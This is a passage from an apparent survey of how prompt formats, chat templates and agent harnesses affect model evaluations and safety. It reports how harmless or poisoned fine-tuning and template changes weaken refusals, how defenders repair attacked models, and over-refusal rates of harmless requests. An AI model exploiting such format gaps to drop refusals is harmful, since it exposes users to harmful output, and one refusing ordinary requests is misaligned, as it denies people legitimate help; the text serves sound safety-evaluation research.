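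A scoring program may also fail to read the answer. Mehta asked four models the same questions in five formats, one of which required the answer as JSON, a standard data format. Phi-4 usually put a code-block marker before its JSON, so the program could read only 2.8% of its answers, and its measured accuracy was 0.7%. Its measured accuracy exceeded 75% with another format. Across all the models and formats, measured accuracy largely tracked the share of answers the program could read.

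In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with automatic scoring that ranks answer options by the probability the model assigns to them. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. Some sensitivity remained when human annotators marked answers to 300 questions from six benchmarks. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

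Evaluators should report the share of readable responses separately. They can also calculate the gap twice, once counting every unreadable response as showing the behaviour and once as not showing it. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, they need a better scorer. But an unreadable response is still a failure for an operator whose software requires JSON.

A language-model judge needs a prompt that stays fixed when the context changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges choose the better of two responses, and gave each judge equivalent instructions in different wordings. One judge's majority choice stayed the same across wordings on eight of ten questions, and the other's on seven of ten. If the judge's instructions change along with the context, the evaluator cannot separate their effects.

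Some changes harm every model. Romanou and colleagues measured the largest accuracy loss from each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Loss from typos and other word-level changes (points) | Loss from extra characters around the prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 |
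| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, so a similar loss in another model is weak evidence about its training. The effect of extra characters varied much more between models. Size alone doesn't explain the variation, since Qwen3-8B lost more than twice as much as the smaller Qwen3-4B. A difference like that is worth following up with a before-and-after control. Likewise, if a new agent harness lowers every model's score by the same amount, the harness is probably worse overall, and the drop is not evidence that any one model depends on its training setup.

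Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a new format makes a model answer ten harmful requests that it used to refuse, and refuse ten others that it used to answer, the gap in refusal rates is zero. Evaluators should count the prompts that changed in each direction and read some of them.

### How many samples a test needs

Small tests can produce false alarms. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models questions from the American law school admission test in three prompt styles. One small model scored 53%, 60% and 70% on 77 questions, a statistically significant difference, but 63%, 62% and 63% on 1,037 questions.

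Small tests can also miss real effects, so a non-significant difference does not show that a model is stable. Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit, here 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed in every comparison, while the two smallest models passed in none, although their differences were not significant either.

For rare misconduct, the usual result is zero bad answers. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For 100 samples:

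(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

A perfect score on 100 samples therefore still allows a true rate of about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

or 2,995 samples without a single bad answer. As a shortcut, the upper limit after n clean samples is about 3/n. One bad answer raises the requirement to about 4,740 samples. A model can also fail this test by bad luck: with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it would get through 2,995 samples without a bad answer only 22% of the time.

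These numbers apply to each context separately. Spreading 3,000 samples over ten variants gives 300 each, which is only enough to bound the rate in any one variant below about 1%. To bound all ten rates below 0.1% with 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can allow a 0.5% error probability for each variant, which requires about 5,300 clean samples per variant.

The calculation also assumes independent samples. Suppose 3% of all possible prompts always produce a bad answer and the rest never do. A random set of 100 prompts has about a 5% chance of containing none of the bad ones. Sampling each prompt 1,000 times would not lower that chance, so claims about new prompts require testing many different prompts.

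Comparing two rare rates takes still more data. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, which leaves open whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes about 25,000 samples. The paper describes a method that needs fewer samples, which measures failures at several points between the model and a less safe variant, then extrapolates the trend. The estimate is reliable only if the trend continues.

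### FormatSpread and later findings

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method, FormatSpread, which searches over equivalent prompt formats. A grammar generates the formats by varying details such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage", the spacing between fields, capitalisation and the numbering of options. The wording of the labels stays the same, so the meaning should too. The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

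Testing hundreds of formats in full would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of many slot machines pays best. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the budget was divided evenly among the formats.

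Across 53 tasks, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The largest difference for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. On one task, replacing two colons with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, and a series of small format changes did not steadily improve or worsen results. An evaluator therefore cannot test a few formats and safely infer the results for the rest.

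FormatSpread does not show whether post-training caused the sensitivity. It treats the training format like any other, and several of the models that Sclar and colleagues tested were base models. The spread also tends to grow as the search covers more formats. Similarly, the worst variant in any swap test can look worse than it is. If 20 variants all have a true refusal rate of 90%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 prompts, the lowest result will typically be around 84% by chance. The evaluator should test the apparent worst variant again on new prompts.

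Newer models are generally less sensitive, with exceptions. In Ku's tests, the strongest reasoning models stayed within about 2 points across prompt styles. Romanou and colleagues found larger effects. Averaged over types of change, their most damaging changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.6 points and GPT-5's by 5.1. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more fragile. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points, under the word-level changes that had the largest effects.

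A model that is stable on average can still fail badly in one format. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a legal classification task in which about half the correct answers were yes. The model answered yes 98.7% of the time with a standard prompt containing worked examples, but only 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt, where its accuracy was 92.9%.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether answers are correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that the evidence justifies testing whether safety scores depend on format but does not show that they do. A model could answer science questions reliably across formats and still refuse harmful requests in only one.

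### Choosing the variants

No test can cover every context, so the choice of variants determines what the gap means. Some variants should be changes that operators are likely to make, such as writing their own system prompts, renaming tools, requesting JSON, inserting retrieved documents, or running the model on software that may build the chat template slightly differently. Logs of real use are the best guide to which changes are common. If the average is meant to predict behaviour in deployment, common changes should count for more. The result on the worst variant needs no weighting, because even a rare configuration can serve many users. A developer who also trains on varied harnesses, as a later section describes, must keep some variants out of training to measure whether the behaviour carries over.

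Other variants should resemble the training data, even if few operators would write them. These matter most for detecting bad habits, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. For example, if a model learned from flawed code, the evaluator can ask it everyday questions in a coding format, a case that a later section examines. It also helps to vary how closely the prompts resemble the training data, from an exact copy of its format to a single shared feature. If misconduct rises with resemblance, that is a good indication of which data to inspect.

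## Chat templates and the refusals that depend on them

The chat template is usually the most constant feature of post-training, so it is a natural first candidate for a swap test. Such tests are also relevant to the many operators who fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data and must choose a template for training.

### What a chat template looks like

Before a model reads a user's question, software inserts it into a template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the templates of three model families with the question "What percussion instruments are easy to learn?" The table lists the parts in the order the model reads them.

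| Part | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start-of-text token | Start-of-text token | None |
| System turn | The word "system" between two header tokens, the system prompt, an end-of-turn token | None | Turn-opening token, "system", a default text that names the model and calls it a helpful assistant, end-of-turn token |
| User turn | "user" between two header tokens, the question, an end-of-turn token | Turn-opening token, "user", the question, end-of-turn token | Turn-opening token, "user", the question, end-of-turn token |
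| Opening of the reply | "assistant" between two header tokens | Turn-opening token, "model" | Turn-opening token, "assistant" |

The input stops where the reply begins, and the model answers by predicting what comes next. The markers are special tokens that developers reserve for this purpose, so they rarely occur in ordinary writing. The same question can also reach a model as plain text. Budathoki and colleagues use a plain format that has an introductory sentence and the headings "Instruction" and "Response", but no special tokens.

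Safety training almost always uses the chat template because users' requests will arrive in it. An SFT example puts a harmful request in the user's turn and a refusal in the assistant's turn, and RL samples responses from the start of the assistant's turn. Every refusal in this training therefore follows the marker that opens that turn. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adds that these markers appear too rarely in pre-training for models to learn them well, which leaves the markers prone to picking up biases later. Most of what a model associates with them must therefore come from post-training.

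### What changes when the template is removed

The template affects how models speak of themselves. Besides the disclaimers described in the previous section, *As a Language Model* counted claims to feelings or experiences, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". When asked about themselves, the post-trained models made such claims in 1% of responses with the template and 15% without it. The base models made them in 5.5% of plain-text responses. Post-training therefore seems to have made these claims more common in plain text, though they almost disappear inside the template. The pattern held in all eight models, but the study used only ten such questions, each asked ten times per model.

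Part of this effect is visible in the models' activations, the numbers passed between layers. In three of the models, the study computed the average difference between activations when the model was disclaiming and when it was not, then added that difference at every generated token. Without the template, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's disclaimer rate from 33% to 53%, almost exactly the 52% it had with the template. The other two models also reached or exceeded the rates they had with it. A random vector of the same size, added as a control, had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, so the evidence for Qwen is weaker. Anyone who treats a model's statements about itself as evidence of its nature should at least collect them both with and without the template.

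The template can also make a model worse at using a document that the user supplies. Wang and colleagues tested eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking for the information in that sentence. Most made more errors after post-training than their base versions. Removing the template reduced the errors, in some cases below the base model's level, so the template had been partly suppressing a skill that survived post-training. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, missed 7.9% of the keywords with the template and 4.2% without it.

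Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to attend less to the user's words. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In the parts of the network the researchers examined, the template shifted attention from the user's tokens to the assistant's. They tested this explanation by reducing attention to everything except the user's text. Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, less than half the way to the 95.8% it reached without the template. The attention shift explains some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

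A likely source of the bias is training examples that a model can answer from memory. By the researchers' measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three public datasets depended strongly on the user's text. They added a special token to those instructions during SFT and to every prompt in testing. One Llama-2-7B model then retrieved 70% of the hidden keywords instead of 34%, though its score on a general conversation test fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The remedy still relies on a cue, though a deliberate one, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model may also learn to associate the new token with unrelated stylistic habits in the examples that carry it.

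Refusals depend on the template too: small changes to it can sharply lower the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Qi and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the least safe way to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat was with the same template that users would later use. This is also the obvious way to fine-tune, since it usually gives the best results on the new task.

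They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. They varied the training and test templates independently. One template had only the chat markers. Another added the system prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2, which instructs the model to give helpful but safe answers. A third put the standard wording of the Alpaca dataset inside the chat markers. The table gives the percentage of 400 harmful requests that the model answered, counting only responses that GPT-4 gave the highest of five harmfulness scores.

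| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with markers only | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Markers only | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In every column, the worst result comes from the model fine-tuned with the same template. The last column matters most to an operator who plans to deploy with the safety prompt. With that prompt present at test time, a model that also had it in fine-tuning answered 18.1% of the harmful requests, while one fine-tuned with the chat markers alone answered 1.1%. The safety prompt therefore protected the model only if fine-tuning had left it out. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems slightly, from 33.5% to 30.0%.

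Lyu and colleagues call this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It also reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 27.0% to 4.5%. Stopping the fine-tuning early gave a worse balance between safety and accuracy. Deploying with a different safety prompt from the one used in fine-tuning did not solve the problem. The damage seems to extend beyond the exact wording of the fine-tuning prompt, perhaps to safety prompts in general.

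Another common precaution is to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. The researchers added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses, and the rates in the tests above fell nearly to zero. They then tried 100 harmful requests in a style the added examples did not cover. The model with the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and testing still answered 12 of them, while the model with the prompt only in testing answered 4. Leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning is therefore worth doing even when the data include refusals.

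These experiments used models from 2023, and Lyu and colleagues said they did not understand well why the strategy works. Later work has tested a similar idea on newer models by leaving out the whole chat template.

### Distillation with and without the chat template

In knowledge distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Budathoki and colleagues used this method to train three students that had already gone through safety training: Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The training data were about 11,400 harmless instructions with answers, and the training objective weighted these answers and the teacher's probabilities equally. Student and teacher both read the instructions in their chat templates in one condition and as plain text in the other.

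The researchers then tested the students through the chat template, as most users would use them. Training with the template weakened refusals more in every case. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose from 17.7% to 30.8% after training with the template, but only to 17.8% after training without it. Gemma's rose from 11.6% to 19.6% with the template and 14.3% without it. Llama's rose from 12.2% to 39.8% with the template and 29.8% without it. The 29.8% figure may be atypical, because two other distillation objectives left Llama at about 12.5% without the template. With the template, the same two objectives gave about 26.5%.

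Training without the template also taught the students less. Their answers moved closer to the reference answers, but only by about half as much as with the template for Llama, a quarter as much for Qwen and a sixth as much for Gemma. Some of the safety advantage might therefore reflect weaker learning overall. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because Llama distilled without the template was both less helpful and less safe than Llama after ordinary SFT with the template. That comparison is inconclusive because it changes the training method as well as the template and relies on the unusual 29.8% figure. The effects of fine-tuning in one format, both useful and harmful, may carry over less to the other.

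The cross-template test shows whether the damage is absent or only hidden. The researchers tested every student in both formats on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request. The table shows how many percentage points distillation added to the rate of unsafe answers, compared with the original student in the same test format.

| Student | Trained without template, tested with it | Trained without, tested without | Trained with template, tested with it | Trained with, tested without |
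|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.6 | +15.5 | +4.1 | +19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.1 | +21.1 | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.4 | +12.7 | +4.7 | +9.2 |

Training students without the template did considerable damage, but nearly all of it appeared only when the test also omitted the template. Testing these students only with the template would have made distillation look almost harmless. Training with the template did damage whether or not the test used it. Results on HarmBench were less consistent, although Gemma followed the same pattern there.

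The researchers also removed parts of the template at test time, and no single component explained the damage across all three families. Without the tokens that mark the beginning of the text and the ends of turns, the students trained with the template still gave harmful answers more often than the original models, by 6 to 9 points. When the researchers removed the role markers instead, two of these students were less safe than the originals and the third was slightly safer. With no template around the request, the differences shrank to between 0.6 and 4.1 points. The original models' rates changed a good deal in these tests, so the differences are hard to interpret.

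In another experiment, Budathoki and colleagues gave the student and the teacher different formats. When only the student used the chat template, Llama and Gemma became worse by 1 to 2 points on both benchmarks. When both used it, the increases ranged from 4 to 35 points. These results suggest that the combination matters most, although the paper concludes that the student's template does.

Measurements of the students' activations agree with the behavioural results. For each model, the researchers calculated a refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, and compared it with the original student's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. The similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 after training without the template and 0.53 to 0.75 after training with it. Because the template was present during these measurements, they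 show that plain-text training barely changed how the model processed templated requests, but not how it affected the processing of plain-text requests.

Mixing the two formats was a poor compromise for Gemma. Putting half of the examples in the template produced nearly all of the available improvement in Gemma's answers, but also about two thirds of the damage on SORRY-Bench.

### Why a template confines only part of the damage

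A variant of the toy model from the first section shows how a change of format can protect a model. Suppose that the refusal logit for a harmful request is the sum of a shared weight, which acts in every format, and a weight specific to the current format:

logit of refusal in format f = s + w_f

Suppose the sum is +4 in each of two formats, so the model answers 1.8% of harmful requests in both. Fine-tuning on harmless examples in the first format encourages compliance, which lowers both s and that format's weight. As before, gradient descent changes both weights equally, so a total reduction of 3 lowers each by 1.5. The logit falls to +1 in the first format and to +2.5 in the second, where only the change in s applies. The model then answers 26.9% of harmful requests in the first format and 7.6% in the second.

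The example accounts for two of the main findings. A fine-tuned model is safer in a format that fine-tuning did not use than in the training format, because the lowered weight specific to the training format has no effect there. It is still less safe than before fine-tuning, because the shared weight has also fallen. In Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model fine-tuned with the Alpaca wording answered 8.1% of harmful requests when prompted with the chat markers alone, compared with 46.4% in the training format and 2.8% before fine-tuning.

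Changing the format sometimes gives almost no protection. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on OpenOrca, a broad set of instructions, and tested it with the Alpaca wording. It answered 42.5% to 45.8% of the harmful requests, depending on which of three templates they had used in training, compared with 4.8% for the original model. These figures come from a single training run, but such large increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Broad instruction data may act mostly on the shared part because they teach compliance with many kinds of requests, whereas school mathematics is a narrow task.

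The toy model also doesn't explain why damage spreads more easily from the chat template to plain text than in the other direction. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the role markers are closely tied to refusals, so harmless training that uses the markers overwrites the association. Another explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that refusals in plain text might be partly a by-product of what the model learned inside the template. Plain-text refusals would then weaken whenever templated refusals did, but plain-text training could damage the plain-text refusals and leave the templated ones intact.

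The evidence favours fine-tuning with the usual chat markers and adding the safety prompt only at deployment. Leaving the markers out of fine-tuning too may protect refusals further, but the model performs worse at the new skill. In the mathematics experiment, a model trained in a minimal plain-text format and deployed with the chat markers and safety prompt answered 0.4% of harmful requests instead of 1.1%, but its accuracy was 23.8% instead of 30.0%. With either method, operators need to test the final model in the deployment format and in several others. A company that serves a model through its own interface can enforce a template, but people who download the weights can use any format. Agents add a complication, which the next section discusses, because their system prompts also describe tools.

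### Repairing a model with two teachers

An attacker might publish a fine-tuning dataset that teaches a useful skill but also contains harmful examples. Once a model has been trained on it, a defender has to restore the model's refusals without losing the skill, usually without knowing which chat template the attacker used. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this situation, Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*.

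In ROPD, the student starts as a copy of the compromised model and learns from two teachers whose weights stay fixed. The safety teacher is the model from before the attack, and the task teacher is the compromised model. The training data mix harmful requests with ordinary task examples, each labeled by type. The student learns to match the safety teacher's next-token probabilities on harmful requests and the task teacher's on task examples.

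At each position, the method compares the teacher's K most probable tokens individually and treats all other tokens as a single group. If q is the teacher's probability and p the student's, the loss is

loss = Σ q(v) ln[q(v)/p(v)] + q_rest ln(q_rest/p_rest)

where the sum runs over the K tokens and "rest" means the total probability of the others. To take a simplified case with K = 1, suppose that the safety teacher gives 90% to a token that begins a refusal, and the student gives it 20%. The loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15, and training reduces it by making the refusal more probable. On task examples the student begins as an exact copy of its teacher, so the loss starts at zero and grows only if the safety training disturbs the skill.

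Guo and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it on a mixture of 1,500 harmful examples and data for writing SQL database queries. The compromised model answered about 62% of 700 harmful requests. After repair with ROPD in the model's own chat template, it answered 2.1% to 2.4% when tested in that template, compared with 1.7% for the original model. This held for all three templates used in the attacks. The repaired model was about as accurate on the SQL task as the compromised model.

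The choice of repair template mattered much more for a rival method, SSRD, which adjusts a model's internal representations. After an attack that used the model's own template, SSRD left an attack success rate of 3.1% when the defender also used that template and 46.3% when the defender used a minimal, "raw" one. ROPD was also weaker in the raw template, at 28.3%. The researchers tested each model in the template used to repair it, so these figures also reflect differences between the test formats. Even the original Llama 2 answered 18.6% of the requests in the raw template. ROPD's rate was about 10 points above that baseline, and SSRD's was about 28 points above it.

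In a second test, the researchers changed the template only after the repair. They repaired the models in the models' own template, then gave them the same requests in the raw one. The rate rose from 2.4% to 19.7% for ROPD and from 3.1% to 22.3% for SSRD. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that current repairs depend on the prompt. But ROPD's 19.7% is almost the same as the original model's 18.6%. A student that imitates an earlier model can't be expected to be much safer than that model, so the simplest explanation for ROPD is that the repair succeeded and restored the original model's weakness in the raw template along with its refusals.

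When the model was repaired in the raw template but deployed in its own, it still answered 35.6% of the harmful requests after 1,500 repair examples and 26.0% after 6,500. Repairing it in its own template lowered the rate to 2.4% with only 1,500 examples. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's template should therefore repair the model in the template it will be deployed with.

### Training refusals to survive without the template

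ROPD restores the original refusals, along with any dependence they had on the template. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this dependence during safety training. They work with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and address two shortcuts at once: refusing only when the template is present, and refusing whenever a request contains certain sensitive words.

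The method first looks for words that trigger refusals. It takes a harmful request that the model refuses, hides one token at a time, and measures how much the log-probability of the refusal changes. It averages the result over three formats, from the bare request to the full template, and selects up to 15 of the most influential tokens. Another model then writes a harmless request that uses the same tokens. For example, a request for help with an attack on a computer system might become a question about defending one. The method adds these harmless requests to the training data with helpful answers, so the sensitive words alone no longer predict a refusal.

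To deal with the template, the method processes each harmful training example twice. The first pass is normal. In the second, it blocks the model's attention to the template tokens, so that the model must produce the same safe response from the request alone. In SFT, the combined loss is

loss = L(response given full input) + α × L(response given input with the template blocked)

where L is the usual SFT loss and α is 0.5. In the terms of the original toy model, the second pass adds training examples with T = 0. This is a narrow form of training over varied contexts, which a later section examines. In RL, the method applies the second term only to responses that a grader has scored as safe, and it scales the term down if it would otherwise overwhelm the reward signal.

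Liu and colleagues measured the percentage of harmful requests that a model resisted, with and without the template, on three benchmarks. The main results are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. RealSafe-R1 is an earlier safety-trained version of the same model.

| Training | Harmful requests resisted, with template | Without template | Drop (points) | Harmless requests refused |
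|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 90.2% | 77.4% | 12.8 | 48.7% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 96.7% | 87.7% | 9.0 | 69.0% |
| DeShortcut-Align, SFT | 86.1% | 82.5% | 3.6 | 33.7% |
| SFT with template blocking only | 91.1% | 86.2% | 4.8 | 48.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 99.9% | 93.4% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| DeShortcut-Align, RL | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

The SFT version of DeShortcut-Align cut the average drop to 3.57 points, compared with 8.99 for RealSafe-R1. But a smaller drop does not mean a safer model. RealSafe-R1 resisted more harmful requests in both formats, though it also refused more than two thirds of the harmless ones. The RL version of DeShortcut-Align also had a smaller drop than ordinary RL, but only because it was slightly less safe with the template; the two were equally safe without it. It clearly improved the treatment of harmless requests, refusing fewer than half as many as ordinary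 RL.

The SFT model trained with template blocking alone provides the best evidence that blocking works. Without the template, it resisted 9 percentage points more of the harmful requests than ordinary SFT did, and it did no worse when the template was present. Adding the harmless requests that contain sensitive words then lowered safety by about 4 to 5 points but greatly reduced unnecessary refusals.

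The benefit varied between models. On Qwen3-4B, the SFT version reduced the drop only from 15.8 to 12.9 points, while the RL version reduced it from 13.5 to 5.4. The method also requires a list of tokens to block. Developers can easily write this list for a chat template because they know its tokens, but they cannot list cues that they have not noticed.

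## Tool formats and system prompts that agents come to depend on

A chat template only marks who is speaking, but an agent's harness also determines what the model can do. A model that depends on its training harness can therefore fail at tasks it could otherwise solve when an operator renames a tool or switches to different software.

### What a harness adds to a model

A language model repairing a program relies on its harness (many papers say "scaffold") to show it files, run its commands, return the results and end the run. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six parts, which present observations, manage the context, run the control loop, carry out actions, store files and other state, and check the work. They also point out that the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding harness, substantially improved results by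 redesigning the interface around an unchanged model. The system prompt usually explains the tools to the model, so changing the tools often means changing the system prompt too.

Suppose a function should return the number of pages needed to display some search results, but rounds down. With 21 results and 10 per page, it returns 2 instead of 3. In a harness whose only tool is a command line, the model can repair the function with a text-replacement command:

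```
sed -i 's|total // size|(total + size - 1) // size|' pager.py
```

A harness with a dedicated editing tool might require a JSON object instead:

```
{"name": "edit_file",
 "arguments": {"path": "pager.py",
               "old_text": "total // size",
               "new_text": "(total + size - 1) // size"}}
```

Both versions make the same change to the same file. But if the model writes the first version in the second harness, the harness cannot parse it and the file stays unchanged. The benchmark then records a failure, even though the model found the bug and wrote a correct fix.

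### Three kinds of dependence and their traces in logs

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a coding agent, distinguishes three ways a model can overfit when RL always uses the same harness. It does not measure how common each is, and its main benchmark comparison uses only one harness, Claude Code.

A model with format overfitting depends on one way of writing actions, so when the format changes, the harness fails to parse more of the model's calls. This kind of overfitting is the easiest to find because most harnesses log invalid calls. The KAT developers also tracked calls with missing or incorrect parameters, and calls that the model placed inside its reasoning, where the harness does not check for them. Another sign is a call to a tool that the current harness lacks. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) noticed that Qwen3.5-397B occasionally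 made such calls.

Even capable models can have severe problems with tool formats. For the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team measured how often models wrote correctly formatted tool calls in five coding harnesses. GLM-4.7 did so 100% of the time in one harness and 0% in another. GPT-5.2's rates ranged from 14% to 84%.

Context-structure overfitting is dependence on how the training harness arranges the history. Some harnesses keep every earlier step, some keep only the most recent ones, and others replace old steps with a summary. The KAT report says only that behaviour degrades when the layout changes. The harness logs no error when this happens, so evaluators have to look for indirect signs. Likely signs are rereading files, repeating commands or the agent contradicting its own findings soon after the harness has shortened the history. The history can also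 change unintentionally. In tasks of about 200 turns, the KAT developers found that standard inference software had split the text into tokens differently from the model's original output in about 40% of samples.

A model with control-flow overfitting relies on cues from the harness about when to reflect and when to stop, and fails to plan by itself in a harness without those cues. Its tool calls may all be valid, so the logs would more likely show edits without a test afterwards, runs that end too early, or runs that reach the step limit. An agent used to a harness that submits its work automatically might finish a repair and never submit it.

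An operator may be able to fix a format problem with a small program that translates the model's calls. This won't help if the model failed to plan, so it is worth reading the logs before deciding what to fix.

### The cross-harness matrix

The most direct test for this dependence is to train one copy of a model in each of several harnesses, then test every copy in every harness. The results form a matrix with a row for each training harness and a column for each test harness. If the copies learned general skills, scores within each column will be similar. If they depend on their training harness, scores will be highest on the diagonal, where the training and test harnesses match.

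Peng and colleagues did this with two harnesses for software repair. OpenHands offers many tools and returns structured results, while mini-swe-agent has only a few basic tools. A larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, solved real GitHub issues in both harnesses. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on successful runs from each harness, with about 12,000 runs per copy and otherwise identical training. They tested both copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. An agent resolves an issue if its code changes pass hidden tests.

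| Training harness | Issues resolved in mini-swe-agent | Issues resolved in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Each copy resolved more than half the issues in its own harness and far fewer in the other. Before this training, the original model resolved 22.0% in OpenHands, so the copy trained in mini-swe-agent gained nothing in OpenHands and may have become slightly worse. Peng and colleagues give no score for the original model in mini-swe-agent, so it is unclear whether the copy trained in OpenHands improved there.

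Changing the harness lowered the mini-swe-agent copy's score by 38.9 points and the OpenHands copy's by 25.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that OpenHands runs transfer slightly better because they contain richer tools and more structured results, but mini-swe-agent may simply be the easier harness. The two copies averaged 43.0% in mini-swe-agent and 36.3% in OpenHands, a difference of 6.7 points. That difference accounts for most of the 9 points between the two mismatched scores, 28.0% and 19.0%. The remaining 2.3 points are small enough to be chance, especially with one training run per harness.

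The Qwen team found a similar dependence earlier in training, when it continued pre-training on records of agents at work. More data from one harness steadily improved results in that harness, but transfer to others remained limited. Models trained on OpenHands data did poorly in SWE-agent, while models trained on SWE-agent data did moderately well in OpenHands. In Orchard, the OpenHands data seemed to transfer better, if anything, although the other harness there was mini-swe-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent. Neither result supports a general rule about which harness teaches the skills that transfer best.

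Other groups' published models have the same problem. Scale-SWE resolves 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, according to its developers. When Peng and colleagues ran it in mini-swe-agent and in a third harness, Kimi-CLI, it produced malformed tool calls and had no measurable score. OpenSWE-32B has a published score of 62.4%, but resolved 54.9% in mini-swe-agent and only 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. Kimi-CLI does not fully explain these failures, because a model that Peng and colleagues had trained on both of their harnesses resolved 45.0% there. That model also learned from more varied tasks and teachers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using two harnesses.

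### Dependence and harness quality

A model may score lower in a new harness only because the harness is worse. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, the Qwen team tested seven models in both SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. All seven did better in SWE-agent, by 5.5 points on average, probably because it is the better harness. But Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 1.4 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 13.6. DeepSeek-V3.2's extra gain could come from dependence on SWE-agent, but confirming that would require knowing which harnesses its developers used in training.

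The matrix separates the two effects. Let R(i, j) be the score of a model trained in harness i and tested in harness j. For harnesses A and B, the average advantage of a match is

D = [R(A, A) + R(B, B)]/2 − [R(A, B) + R(B, A)]/2

If harness A adds 10 points to every model's score, R(A, A) and R(B, A) both rise by 10 and D stays the same. D also stays the same if one training set raises scores equally under both test harnesses. In Orchard, D is 55.7 − 23.5 = 32.2 points, much larger than the 6.7 points by which the test harnesses differed on average. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the test harness depends on the training harness.

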